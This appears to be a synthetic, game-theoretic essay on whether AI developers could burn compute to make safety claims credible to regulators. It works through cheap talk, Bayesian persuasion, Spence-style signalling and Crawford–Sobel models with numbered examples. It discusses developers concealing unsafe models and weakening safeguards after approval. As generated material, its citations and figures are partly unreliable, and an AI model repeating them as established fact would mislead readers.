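# Burning compute to make AI safety claims credible to regulators

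## Why a regulator cannot simply believe a safety claim

In economics, money burning means destroying something valuable to make a claim believable. Most of the theory is about money, but an AI developer could do the same with compute, the processing time on specialised chips that it needs to train and run its models. It might leave a large cluster of chips idle for a month, or run pointless calculations on it, and tell a regulator that only a company with a safe model would accept the loss. Economists have worked out in some detail when this argument holds and who gains if it does. They start from the more basic problem that a plain statement sometimes carries no information, even when it is true.

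Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks AI developers face this kind of problem. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay written before the November 2024 US election, he calls a system or an organisation benign if it poses no significant danger to third parties. Showing that a developer meets even this narrow definition would take strong evidence. Outsiders would need high confidence that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves steal a model and cause one. They would also need to know that its statements about risks, safeguards and uses are complete and accurate, that it has no present plan to do harm, and that they would see signs in good time if this changed.

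Brundage gives two reasons why benignness is hard to show. AI is a general-purpose technology, so people can put the same system to harmless and harmful uses, and the information needed to prove it benign may expose trade secrets, private data or security arrangements. Outside checks can fail badly even for cars, a much narrower technology, as Volkswagen's emissions scandal showed. If the problem stays unsolved, companies and militaries that cannot tell whether their rivals are taking precautions will skip their own to keep up. The word "benignness" can mislead, though, because nobody knows in advance that the next model will be safe. Outsiders need a method that gives different results for safe and unsafe models.

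Outsiders still lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes four levels of assurance for audits. The best current practice reaches the lowest level. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. In the month the paper appeared, Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that Brundage had founded AVERI, an institute based on the idea that AI companies should not audit themselves.

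Governments have begun to review models before release. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described a US scheme that was officially voluntary but may not have been in practice. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system whose framework the administration had not published. Assuming a regulator with clear power to approve or block a release is therefore a simplification, but not a far-fetched one.

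### One developer, one regulator, one decision

Take a developer that has just finished a model. The model is either safe or unsafe, and the developer knows which. Economists call the developer the sender, the regulator the receiver, and the thing that only the sender knows its type. The regulator knows only that a model like this one is safe with probability 0.3. That starting probability is its prior; the probability it holds after hearing or seeing something from the developer is its posterior. It can approve the model or refuse it, with these payoffs:

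| | Regulator approves | Regulator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Model is safe | developer 1, regulator 1 | developer 0, regulator 0 |
| Model is unsafe | developer 1, regulator −1 | developer 0, regulator 0 |

If the regulator thinks the model is safe with probability *p*, approval is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, to it on average. Refusal is worth 0. So it approves only if *p* is at least 1/2. At exactly 1/2 it is indifferent and, by the usual convention, approves. At the prior of 0.3, approval is worth −0.4 on average, so it refuses.

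The numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a prosecutor wants a conviction, a judge wants to convict only the guilty, and the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. They are convenient, but 0.3 is not an estimate of the share of real models that are safe.

### Why the words change nothing

Suppose the developer tells the regulator that the model is safe. This is cheap talk: the statement costs nothing to make, and the regulator cannot check it. Assume for a moment that the regulator believes it. A developer with an unsafe model then gets 1 by saying the words and 0 by admitting the truth, so it says them. A developer with a safe model says them too. The regulator can follow this reasoning as well as anyone. It hears the same sentence in every case, and Bayes' rule gives

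P(safe, given the claim) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3.

The posterior equals the prior, and the regulator refuses.

A partly honest arrangement would not last. If unsafe developers made the claim only three times in seven, the posterior after the claim would rise to 1/2 and the regulator could approve. But then every unsafe developer that kept quiet would be passing up a payoff of 1, so soon they would all make the claim. The same is true of any arrangement in which some developers win approval. A developer uses only the messages that give it the best chance of approval, so every message in use must give the same chance. If that chance were above zero, the regulator's posterior would have to be at least 1/2 after every message. But posteriors must average out to the prior of 0.3, which is impossible if they are all at least 1/2, so the chance of approval is zero. *Commitment and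 Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2025) gives the same answer for the courtroom version, where the judge ignores the prosecutor and always acquits.

The developer with a safe model loses most from this. Approval would be worth 1 each to the developer and the regulator, but nothing the developer says can secure it.

Cheap talk is sometimes informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine Sally, who knows her own ability, and a firm with one demanding job and one undemanding job to fill. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the firm can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, the firm learns nothing from what she says. In their account, a sensible listener starts from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then asks, "Why would she want me to think that?"

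The developer in the base case is in the second Sally's position. Its motives are transparent, which in this literature means that every type of sender wants the same decision equally strongly. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) gives the examples of salespeople on commission, politicians who want to win and lawyers who want a favourable ruling. A sender with transparent motives can still influence the decision in some settings. In one of the paper's examples, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing, and the think tank values these at 1, 2 and 0. The two reforms are equally likely to be the good one, and the lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 75% sure of it. The think tank recommends reform 2 whenever that is the good one and a third of the time when it is not, and otherwise recommends reform 1. A recommendation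 of reform 2 then leaves the lawmaker exactly 75% sure and willing to follow it half the time. This gives the think tank a payoff of 1 on average, the same as it gets from recommending reform 1, so it has no reason to misuse either message. A regulator that can only approve or refuse gives the developer no middle option like reform 1.

How well the assumption fits real developers is debatable. A company that knows its model is unsafe may expect accidents, lawsuits and lost customers after release, and so want approval less than a company with a safe model. If the difference is large, the regulator could use it to help tell the two apart. The base case leaves this difference out, which makes the problem harder. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses evolutionary game theory to reach a similar view about AI developers in particular. A declaration of ethical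 commitment cannot signal ethical intent on its own, because it would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour.

### What a binding promise would be worth

Now suppose the developer can commit to a rule for what it will disclose before it learns whether its model is safe, and cannot depart from that rule afterwards. Economists call this full commitment, and the theory of how best to use it is called Bayesian persuasion, after Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper.

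One available rule is to disclose everything. The regulator then approves the safe models and no others, 30% of the total. The developer can do better with a rule that is deliberately vague. It issues a clearance for every safe model and, at random, for 3/7 of the unsafe ones:

- It clears the model with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.
- After a clearance, the posterior is 0.3 / 0.6 = 1/2, and the regulator approves.
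- Without a clearance, which happens 40% of the time, the posterior is 0, and the regulator refuses.

The posteriors average to the prior, as they must: 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The developer can clear at most 3/7 of the unsafe models, because the regulator approves only if a cleared model is at least as likely to be safe as unsafe. Safe models make up 0.3 of all models, so cleared unsafe models can make up at most another 0.3, out of the 0.7 that are unsafe.

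A set of safety tests, chosen in advance, that passes every safe model and three in seven unsafe ones would have exactly the same effect as this rule, even though the rule sounds outrageous when stated that way. The regulator knows all this and still approves, because at a posterior of 1/2 approving is no worse for it than refusing.

| Arrangement | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Developer's average payoff | Regulator's average payoff |
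|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | all | none | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Best rule for the developer | all | 3/7 | 0.6 | 0 |

The value of commitment is the sender's payoff with full commitment minus its payoff from cheap talk, here 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. A rule that treats all unsafe models alike can earn the sender at most 0.3, so half of that value depends on the randomness. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication, including costly signals, can give the sender more than full commitment does. Burning compute therefore cannot raise this developer's average payoff above 0.6. Under the developer's favourite rule, the regulator is no better off than if it had refused everything, so an arrangement that makes a developer's claims believable need not benefit the regulator.

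The rule is hard to keep because it requires a developer with an unsafe model to withhold the clearance four times in seven and accept a payoff of 0, when issuing it would bring 1 if the regulator trusts clearances. A developer free to choose after seeing its result would clear every unsafe model. The regulator would expect this, and the posterior after a clearance would fall back to 0.3. If the developer can break its promise unseen, the promise is therefore worth nothing, instead of the 0.6 it was worth when made.

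Some institutions do enforce such promises. Kamenica and Gentzkow give two examples. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to hand over material evidence that favours the accused. Sponsors of drug trials must submit the design to the regulator beforehand, and departing from it invalidates the study. AI developers are less tightly bound. Brundage and colleagues note that even when developers share non-public information with outside assessors, they can have considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what anyone publishes.

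### Destroying something instead

A developer that cannot bind itself and whose claims are not believed might burn money instead. *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) defines money burning in the strict sense as a pure loss whose size does not depend on the sender's type. The best-known costly signal in economics, education in Michael Spence's model, differs because studying costs able workers less than others, which lets employers infer ability from it. A month of idle chips costs a developer much the same whether its model is safe or unsafe. In the base case, a developer that burns an amount *b* ends up with 1 − *b* after an approval and −*b* after a refusal, whatever its type. *Money talks?* (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) calls burned money "a pure social waste" that nevertheless measures very precisely how much a sender will pay to have its type recognized.

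Such a sacrifice can inform the regulator without benefiting the developer. It informs the regulator if it moves the regulator's posterior away from 0.3, and far enough to reach 1/2. In the base case, it benefits the developer if the developer's average payoff, after subtracting what it burned, is above the 0 it gets from cheap talk. Suppose that developers with safe models each burned an amount worth 1, and developers with unsafe models burned nothing. The regulator would learn which models were safe, approve that 30%, and gain 0.3 on average. The developer would burn exactly what approval was worth to it, so its average payoff would still be 0. *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication* (Liu and Yu, 2024) builds its analysis on this gap between credibility and gain, and finds that whether the developer benefits depends on whether it burns voluntarily or a third party enforces the burning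 under rules fixed in advance.

A regulator may still be unable to check the sacrifice. In Liu and Yu's model, the receiver observes how much the sender has burned, but a regulator cannot see this by looking at a data centre. It would have to establish that the chips stood idle or did pointless work, and that the developer gave up a valuable use for them.

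## When a voluntary sacrifice separates safe developers from unsafe ones

Suppose for now that the regulator can see exactly how much compute a developer has burned. The developer learns whether its model is safe and then chooses whether to burn any compute. Call a developer safe if its model is safe, and unsafe otherwise. A burn of a given size separates the two if safe developers are willing to make it and unsafe developers are not.

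Write Vs for what approval is worth to a safe developer and Vu for what it is worth to an unsafe one. In the base case both were 1, but they may differ. Write cs and cu for what a safe and an unsafe developer lose by giving up one unit of compute. If the regulator approves any developer that burns *b* units and refuses all others, then:

- A safe developer ends up with Vs − cs × *b* if it burns and 0 if it does not, so it burns if *b* is at most Vs/cs.
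- An unsafe developer ends up with Vu − cu × *b* if it burns and 0 if it does not, so it keeps its compute if *b* is at least Vu/cu.

The burn therefore separates the types if

Vu/cu ≤ *b* ≤ Vs/cs.

Each ratio is the largest amount of compute that a developer of that type would give up for approval. When *b* lies between them, the safe developers burn compute and the unsafe ones do not, so the regulator has no reason to change its rule. The developers have no reason to change course either, and economists call this a separating equilibrium. In the base case both ratios equal 1, so the only burn that separates the two types takes away the whole value of approval.

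The condition does not depend on the prior of 0.3. If the burn separates safe developers from unsafe ones, it would convince even a regulator that initially thought only one model in a hundred was safe.

### From education to advertising

The condition has the same form as one Spence (1973) derived for education in *Job Market Signaling*. In that model, an employer cannot tell workers who are worth 1 to it from workers who are worth 2. A quantity *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers forgo education if 2 − *y\** is below 1, and more productive workers get it if 2 − *y\**/2 is above 1, so education separates the groups for any *y\** between 1 and 2. If a unit of education instead costs the two groups a₁ and a₂, the range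 runs from 1/a₁ to 1/a₂. The numerator is the pay rise, which is the same for both groups. Spence concludes that education could never give the employer useful information if its cost were also the same for both.

Money burning can meet this condition even though, by definition, it costs every type the same, because the ratios also differ when approval, or whatever else the sender is after, is worth more to one type than to the other. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) points out that burned money can signal private information in various situations, and cites advertising as one example.

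In the 1970s, the economist Phillip Nelson proposed that, for goods customers can judge only after buying them, advertising can signal quality even when it contains almost no information. *A Game Theory Model of Celebrity Endorsements* (Hertzendorf, 1996) explains that a firm with a good product expects customers to come back, so it can afford to spend more on winning them. Customers who see a lavish campaign can infer that the firm expects repeat business. *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1984) formalizes this in a model where a firm can signal quality through both its introductory price and its advertising, and where repeat purchases play a crucial role. Milgrom and Roberts later summed up the message of many campaigns as "We are spending an astronomical amount of money on this ad campaign."

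In Hertzendorf's example, a firm with a good product earns 4 if customers recognise its quality and 2 if they think the product is bad. A firm with a bad product earns 2 if customers mistake it for a good one and 1 if they do not. An advertisement costs 1.1. One advertisement is enough to separate the firms, because it raises the good firm's profit from 2 to 2.9 but would lower the bad firm's from 1 to 0.9 if it copied. Hertzendorf describes an equilibrium in which the good firm buys two advertisements, but that cannot be right on these figures, because the firm would earn 1.8 and could earn 2 by buying none.

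A low-quality firm can also be willing to spend more on advertising than a high-quality one. If a good product costs more to make, the firm with the bad product earns a bigger margin on every first sale, and when customers seldom return, it may gain more from being believed. Another problem is that viewers see only some of a firm's commercials, and Hertzendorf notes that a low-quality firm may get away with imitating only part of a high-quality firm's campaign. Hiring a famous singer helps with this, since someone who sees a single commercial can guess that it cost millions.

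### Three numerical cases

A safe model keeps selling, which is an AI developer's equivalent of repeat business. Suppose half of all unsafe models cause an incident that ends their sales after they have earned 40% of what a safe model would earn. The other half are never detected and earn as much as safe ones. Approval is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 to an unsafe developer. The table compares this case with the base case and two less favourable ones.

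| | Vs | Vu | cs | cu | Burn needed to deter unsafe developers | Most that safe developers will burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Incidents cut sales of unsafe models | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Unsafe developers gain more from approval | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Unsafe developers have spare chips | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 |

When incidents cut the sales of unsafe models, burning compute worth 0.7 separates safe developers from unsafe ones. An unsafe developer would do equally well whether or not it burned the compute, and by the usual convention it keeps it. A safe developer gives up 0.7 for an approval worth 1, a net gain of 0.3. Since only 30% of developers are safe, a developer's average payoff before it learns its type is 0.09. The regulator's average payoff is 0.3, the same as under full disclosure.

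The result depends heavily on when incidents happen. If they came only after 80% of the value had been earned, approval would be worth 0.9 to an unsafe developer. The burn would then have to rise to 0.9, leaving a safe developer with only 0.1.

Any burn between 0.7 and 1 gives the regulator the same information, so a regulator that expects 0.9 learns no more than one that expects 0.7. Spence makes the same point about education: raising the required level uses up resources without improving the sorting. In another equilibrium, the regulator ignores sacrifices, so developers make none and the regulator never sees evidence that it is wrong. This equilibrium is somewhat fragile, because a developer that burned 0.8 could point out that an unsafe developer would lose money by burning that much, even if it won approval. A regulator that followed this reasoning should approve.

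Burns below 0.7 can still have an effect. Suppose every safe developer burns 0.35, three in seven unsafe developers do the same, and the regulator approves half of those that burn. The posterior after a burn is 1/2, so the regulator is indifferent between approving and refusing, and is willing to randomise. Unsafe developers get 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.35 = 0 on average and have no reason to change what they do, while safe developers get 0.15. The regulator does no better than if it refused everyone. As the burn shrinks towards zero, so does the chance of approval. Kartik proves a related result for a model with a continuum of types and decisions: as the most a sender can burn shrinks to zero, the possible outcomes approach those of cheap talk.

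Approval could instead be worth more to an unsafe developer than to a safe one. Safeguards cost money to build and run, and they make a product slower or more restrictive. If leaving them out saves an unsafe developer 0.5, approval is worth 1.2 to it rather than 0.7. It will then match any burn that a safe developer is willing to make. Only an unsafe developer could profit from a burn above 1, so a burn that large would be evidence against safety.

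Smaller burns do not help here either. If all unsafe developers burned along with the safe ones, the posterior after a burn would stay at 0.3 and the regulator would approve no one. Some unsafe developers would have to hold back, and they would do so only if burning brought them no profit. But unsafe developers value approval at 1.2 and safe developers value it at 1. Whatever the chance of approval, a burn that brings no profit to an unsafe developer is a loss to a safe one, so safe developers would not make it.

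### The deep-pockets objection

In the last row of the table, the safe developer values approval more, which helps separate the two types, but the developers also differ in how much they lose by giving up compute. A company that skimped on safety research may have chips to spare. If it loses only 0.5 per unit, it will burn up to 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 units for approval, while a safe developer stops at 1. At a burn of 1 unit, the unsafe developer gives up 0.5, gains 0.7 and comes out 0.2 ahead, while the safe developer only breaks even. Unlike in Spence's model, the type that the signal is meant to screen out loses less by sending it.

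With these approval values, burning can separate safe developers from unsafe ones only if a unit of compute costs an unsafe developer at least 70% of what it costs a safe one. If the cost differs by type, this is not strictly money burning. But a regulator will probably observe chip-hours, and the same number of chip-hours can cost one company much more than another.

Differences in wealth unrelated to safety also cause problems, though a regulator can sometimes correct for them. Suppose a unit costs a large company 0.5 and a start-up 1.5, whether or not their models are safe. Burns between 1.4 and 2 units separate safe large companies from unsafe ones, but the range for start-ups is about 0.47 to 0.67, so no single requirement works for both. If the regulator can tell large companies from start-ups, it can expect a different burn from each, as Spence's employer can set different education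 requirements for groups it can tell apart. It cannot make this correction for spare capacity it cannot see, and the problem is worst when that capacity comes from neglecting safety.

### When the dangerous type gains more from trust

A study of international conflict reaches the same impasse as the case with Vu = 1.2. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries if it were about to acquire very powerful AI before anyone else. They worry that an adversary might start a preventive war if it feared for its survival. The paper is about states, not firms, but it contains a simple model of sunk costs, which a sender bears whatever it does later.

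State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, that is, the ability to get the outcomes it wants in every area of power and to go on doing so indefinitely. It is either restrained or aggressive, and State B does not know which. The game has three steps:

1. State A learns its type and pays a sunk cost *m* of its choosing.
2. State B sees *m* and decides whether to attack. A war costs each side *c*.
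3. If there is no war, State A gets its advantage and decides whether to exploit it against State B. Doing so is worth V_D to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. It costs State B more than the war would have.

Suppose a sunk cost *m* separated the types, so that State B trusted a state that had paid it and attacked one that had not. A state of either type gets −*c* if it does not pay. A restrained state that pays gets −*m*, so it pays only if *m* is at most *c*. An aggressive state that pays gets V_D − *m*, because it is trusted and then exploits its advantage, so it refuses to pay only if *m* is at least V_D + *c*. Since V_D is positive, no value of *m* meets both conditions, and no sunk cost can separate the types. Patell and Guest find that this still holds if an aggressive state would suffer from leaving its advantage unused.

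In the notation used for developers, trust is worth *c* to the restrained state and *c* + V_D to the aggressive one. With *c* = 1 and V_D = 0.2, these values are 1 and 1.2, as in the earlier case. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about costs that a state can avoid by keeping its word, such as losing assets held in escrow.

The algebra applies to any sender, but the assumption that the dangerous type gains more may not. In the model, nobody can punish State A once it has its advantage. A developer still has to deal with a regulator, the courts and its customers after release. Suppose an unsafe model would earn its developer 1.2 if nobody intervened, and that with probability *d* the regulator discovers the danger halfway through and withdraws its approval. Approval is then worth

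1.2 × (1 − *d*) + 0.6 × *d* = 1.2 − 0.6*d*

to the unsafe developer. This falls to 1 when *d* is one third, and from that point on some burn will separate the types. If the regulator catches five unsafe models in six, the value falls to 0.7, and a safe developer that burns 0.7 keeps 0.3 as before. Mistakes in the other direction raise the bar. If the regulator also wrongly withdraws approval from one safe model in ten at the halfway point, approval is worth only 0.95 to a safe developer, and *d* has to reach about 42%.

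So Patell and Guest's impossibility result does not hold for a regulator that finds and removes dangerous models often enough. Burning is still needed, because an unsafe developer would make 0.6 even if withdrawal at the halfway point were certain, and the threat of withdrawal alone would not keep it from applying. A burn of 0.6 would deter it, because the developer would no longer have time to earn it back.

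The pessimistic result holds again if the regulator cannot act in time. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer might also become so rich or so important to its government that the regulator no longer dared to withdraw approval. Patell and Guest describe a version of this problem for states, the "power shift problem", in which information about how a state behaves today, and costs that look large today, may matter little once AI has greatly increased the state's power.

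### Intentions that change

They also worry that a sender's type may change, because governments change and so do the aims of the people in them. Suppose the sunk cost or some other signal has convinced State B that State A is restrained, but State A will turn aggressive with probability *p* before it gets its advantage. If State B would lose V_B by being exploited, its expected loss from holding back is *p* × V_B. It will hold back only if this is no more than *c*, its loss from war, which means *p* must be at most *c*/V_B. If exploitation would be ten times as bad as war, a risk of just over 10% is enough to make State B attack, however convincing the signal was when State A sent it.

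A regulator that has just seen a convincing burn faces the same calculation. In the base case, it can tolerate a probability of up to 1/2 that the model will become unsafe later. If its loss from an unsafe approval were 9 instead of 1, it could tolerate only 0.1. The developer can retrain the model, remove its safeguards, stop monitoring its use or release a more capable successor under the same approval, even though a trained model does not change by itself as a government does. A burn made before release does not discourage any of this, because the compute is gone whatever the developer does next. The regulator could ask for a new burn with every major update, but this would address only changes the developer had already made.

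### What the developer does not know

All of this assumes that the developer knows whether its model is safe. In practice it has only test results, and a regulator can't learn more from a signal than the sender knows. Suppose 30% of models are safe, and the developer has a private test that 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe models pass. Then a model passes with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and a model that passes is safe with probability 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63.

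If all developers whose models passed the test burn compute and the others do not, the burn perfectly separates developers by test result. But the regulator's belief that a model that passed is safe rises only from 0.3 to 0.63. That is enough for approval in the base case, but 37% of the approved models are unsafe, and the regulator's average payoff is 0.1 instead of 0.3. The developers of those unsafe models burn compute as willingly as the others because their models also passed.

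Uncertainty also makes separation harder to achieve, because a developer must now judge the value of approval from its test result. Take the case in which approval is worth 1 for a safe model and 0.7 for an unsafe one, with equal compute costs:

| Test result | Share of models | Probability that the model is safe | Expected value of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 38% | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Fail | 62% | 0.10 | 0.73 |

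When developers knew whether their models were safe, any burn from 0.7 to 1 separated safe developers from unsafe ones. Now that they have only a test result, a burn must be between 0.73 and 0.89 to separate developers whose models passed from those whose models failed. A developer whose model passed keeps at most 0.16 after burning, about half of the 0.3 that a safe developer could keep before. A less accurate test would narrow the range further.

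Burning more compute cannot push the regulator's belief above 0.63. If the regulator's loss from an unsafe approval were 9 instead of 1, it would need to be 90% sure before approving, and no sacrifice by these developers would be large enough. They would need a better test, one that passed fewer than 4% of unsafe models while still passing 80% of safe ones.

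## What voluntary burning adds to words, and who pays for it

When approval is worth the same to every developer, the regulator can learn which models are safe from how much compute developers burn, but the developers gain nothing by burning it. In the base case, safe developers have to burn 1, the whole value of approval, to set themselves apart from unsafe ones, which burn nothing. Liu and Yu describe the same equilibrium for a salesman who earns a commission of 1 on every sale, whatever the quality of the product.

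The regulator then gains 0.3 on average and the developer gets 0. Under full disclosure, the regulator would approve the same models and their developers would keep the 0.3, so safe developers give up everything they gain from approval to inform the regulator.

The equilibrium is also fragile, because an unsafe developer would lose nothing by copying the burn. If one in seven unsafe developers copied it, the regulator's average payoff would fall to 0.2, and if three in seven did, it would fall to 0. A smaller burn does not help the developer either. If the burn were 0.4, the regulator could approve only 40% of the developers that made it, because a higher chance of approval would lead every unsafe developer to burn too. Both safe and unsafe developers would still end with a payoff of 0.

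### Why no voluntary burn can raise the developer's payoff

The developer's gain is zero for any number of types and decisions, as long as motives are transparent and burning costs every type the same. Call a statement together with an amount burned a signal. The proof has four steps:

1. All types value the regulator's decisions equally and pay the same to burn, so they rank the available signals in the same order. Every signal in use must therefore leave the developer with the same net payoff, *k*. If one left less, nobody would send it.
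2. A signal that includes a burn of *b* leaves *k* only if the regulator's response to it is worth *k* + *b*. Before subtracting the burn, then, every signal in use earns at least *k*.
3. Now take away the burning and let words alone carry the same information. Every message still earns at least *k*, but some earn more, and all developers would want to send those. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that the sender can repair this. If some way of informing the receiver earns at least *k* after every message, and *k* is no less than the sender would get with no communication, then some cheap-talk equilibrium pays exactly *k*.
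4. If *k* is less than the sender would get with no communication, cheap talk already does better, because saying nothing informative is always an equilibrium.

Either way, the best cheap-talk equilibrium pays the developer at least as much as any equilibrium with voluntary burning.

The repair in the third step makes the most rewarding messages less informative. Suppose a message is worth more than *k* to the sender. The sender also uses it in some cases where it is not true, which moves the receiver's posterior back towards the prior. The receiver's decision was worth more than *k* to the sender at the original posterior, and it is worth no more than *k* at the prior. At some posterior in between, the receiver is willing to respond in a way that is worth exactly *k* to the sender, if necessary by randomising between two decisions it likes equally.

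In Lipnowski and Ravid's think tank example, burning benefits the lawmaker and leaves the think tank equally well off. The think tank values reform 1 at 1 and reform 2 at 2. If it burned 1 whenever it recommended reform 2, either recommendation would leave it with 1, so it would have no reason to lie about which reform is good. With words alone it also gets 1, by sometimes recommending reform 2 when reform 1 is the good one. In Lipnowski and Ravid's 2017 draft, a good reform is worth 1 to the lawmaker and a bad one −3, so the lawmaker gets 1/3 on average when the think tank uses words alone and 1 when it burns and recommends truthfully.

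Lipnowski and Ravid note that cheap talk benefits neither side when the lawmaker is considering a single reform, which is similar to a regulator that can only approve or refuse. Therefore, in the base case, no voluntary burn can raise the developer's payoff above 0. A third party that enforces the burning can get around this limit, because it can require the burn for a different message from the one that wins approval.

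Koessler, Laclau and Tomala (2025), in *A belief-based approach to signaling*, reach the result with a shorter argument, which extends Lipnowski and Ravid's theorem to costly signals in general. To find the most the sender can get, one plots its payoff from its best signal against the receiver's belief, fills in every valley with a flat line at the height of the lower of the two sides, and reads off the height of the filled-in curve at the prior. If the sender can signal only by burning, its best signal at every belief is to burn nothing, so the curve is the same as for cheap talk. In the base case the curve is a single step, 0 below a belief of 1/2 and 1 from there on, so it has no valley to fill. A developer with full commitment could use sloping lines as well as flat ones. The line that rises from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 1/2 has a height of 0.6 at the prior, which is the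 commitment payoff in the base case.

Voluntary burning can also leave the developer worse off than words would. Suppose 60% of models are safe, so that the regulator would approve every model without any evidence. The developer then gets 1 for certain, and the regulator gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. In another equilibrium, the regulator expects a burn of 1 and takes its absence as proof that the model is unsafe. Safe developers burn 1 and unsafe ones burn nothing, as before. The regulator's payoff rises to 0.6, but the developer's falls from 1 to 0, because safe developers burn the full value of their approval and unsafe developers are no longer approved.

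### When safety comes in degrees

A developer may not want the most favourable judgement it could get. If its model is moderately safe, it might like the regulator to allow a somewhat wider release than the evidence warrants, but not one so wide that accidents ruin the company. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this kind of conflict in 1982. In the version that economists use most, applied here to a developer:

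- The model's safety is a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows it.
- The regulator hears the developer's claim, chooses an estimate *a* and loses (*a* − *t*)².
- The developer wants the estimate to be too high by a fixed amount *x*, called its bias, and loses (*a* − *t* − *x*)².

Motives are no longer transparent, because the estimate a developer wants depends on how safe its model is. Take a bias of 0.1. The regulator cannot believe exact claims, since a developer at 0.5 would claim 0.6. It can believe coarse ones. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", and the dividing line is *c*. The regulator's estimates are then the midpoints of the two ranges, *c*/2 and (1 + *c*)/2. A developer exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two words, so the estimate it wants, *c* + 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

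*c* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = 0.3.

The regulator's estimate is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A developer at 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. Developers below 0.3 prefer to say "low", even though "high" would bring them a better rating, because 0.65 is further than 0.15 from the estimate they want.

The high grade is wider than the low one by 0.4, and the same reasoning makes each grade wider than the one below it by four times the bias. Three grades would have widths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which total 1.2 and so do not fit between 0 and 1. *Optimal signaling with cheap talk and money burning* (Karamychev and Visser, 2016) restates the general rule that the developer can use *N* grades only if its bias is below 1/(2*N*(*N* − 1)). This limit is 1/4 for two grades, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four.

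The regulator's average loss from knowing only that *t* lies in a range of width *w* is *w*²/12. Weighting the two grades by how often they occur gives 0.3³/12 + 0.7³/12, or about 0.031. The developer has the same loss plus 0.1², because it would like the estimates to be 0.1 higher. The average payoffs are about −0.041 for the developer and −0.031 for the regulator. With no communication they would be −0.093 and −0.083.

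### Burning enough to reveal everything

Suppose instead that the developer can burn compute and that the regulator reads its exact level of safety from the amount. Let *B*(*s*) be the burn that goes with a claim of *s*. A developer whose true level is *t* ends up with

−(*s* − *t* − *x*)² − *B*(*s*).

If it tells the truth, raising its claim slightly brings the estimate closer to what it wants, and its payoff rises at a rate of 2*x*. The burn must rise at the same rate to cancel the temptation. Since the least safe developer has no reason to burn anything, the schedule is *B*(*s*) = 2*xs*. With this schedule the payoff becomes

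−(*s* − *t*)² − 2*xt* − *x*²,

which is highest when *s* = *t*. Large lies therefore do not pay either.

With a bias of 0.1, a developer at 0.5 burns 0.1 and one at 1 burns 0.2. The regulator learns the exact level, so its loss falls to zero. The developer burns 0.1 on average and still loses 0.01 because the estimate is accurate, so its average payoff is −0.11. Compared with the two grades, the regulator gains 0.031 and the developer loses 0.069. The developer would prefer no communication, which gives it an average payoff of −0.093.

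Every developer, however safe its model, does worse when everyone reveals their level by burning than it does with the two grades. The loss is smallest, at 0.0075, for developers at 0, 0.3 and 1. It is largest for a developer at 0.65, which gets the estimate 0.65 in both cases but has to burn 0.13 for it when everyone reveals their level. If this developer stopped burning, the regulator would take it for the least safe kind and set its estimate at 0, and the developer's payoff would fall from −0.14 to about −0.56.

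Here, full revelation beats the two grades only if the regulator's errors count more than about 2.2 times as much as the developer's losses. A weight that high is easy to imagine if the regulator's errors stand for harm to the public, but the model does not determine the weight.

### Words and burning together

A developer could also use words for some levels of safety and burning for others. In *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (1998; journal version 2000), Austen-Smith and Banks added burning to Crawford and Sobel's model and showed that full revelation is an equilibrium. They also claimed that one could start from any cheap-talk equilibrium, keep all its grades, and make room above them for the safest developers to reveal their exact level by burning.

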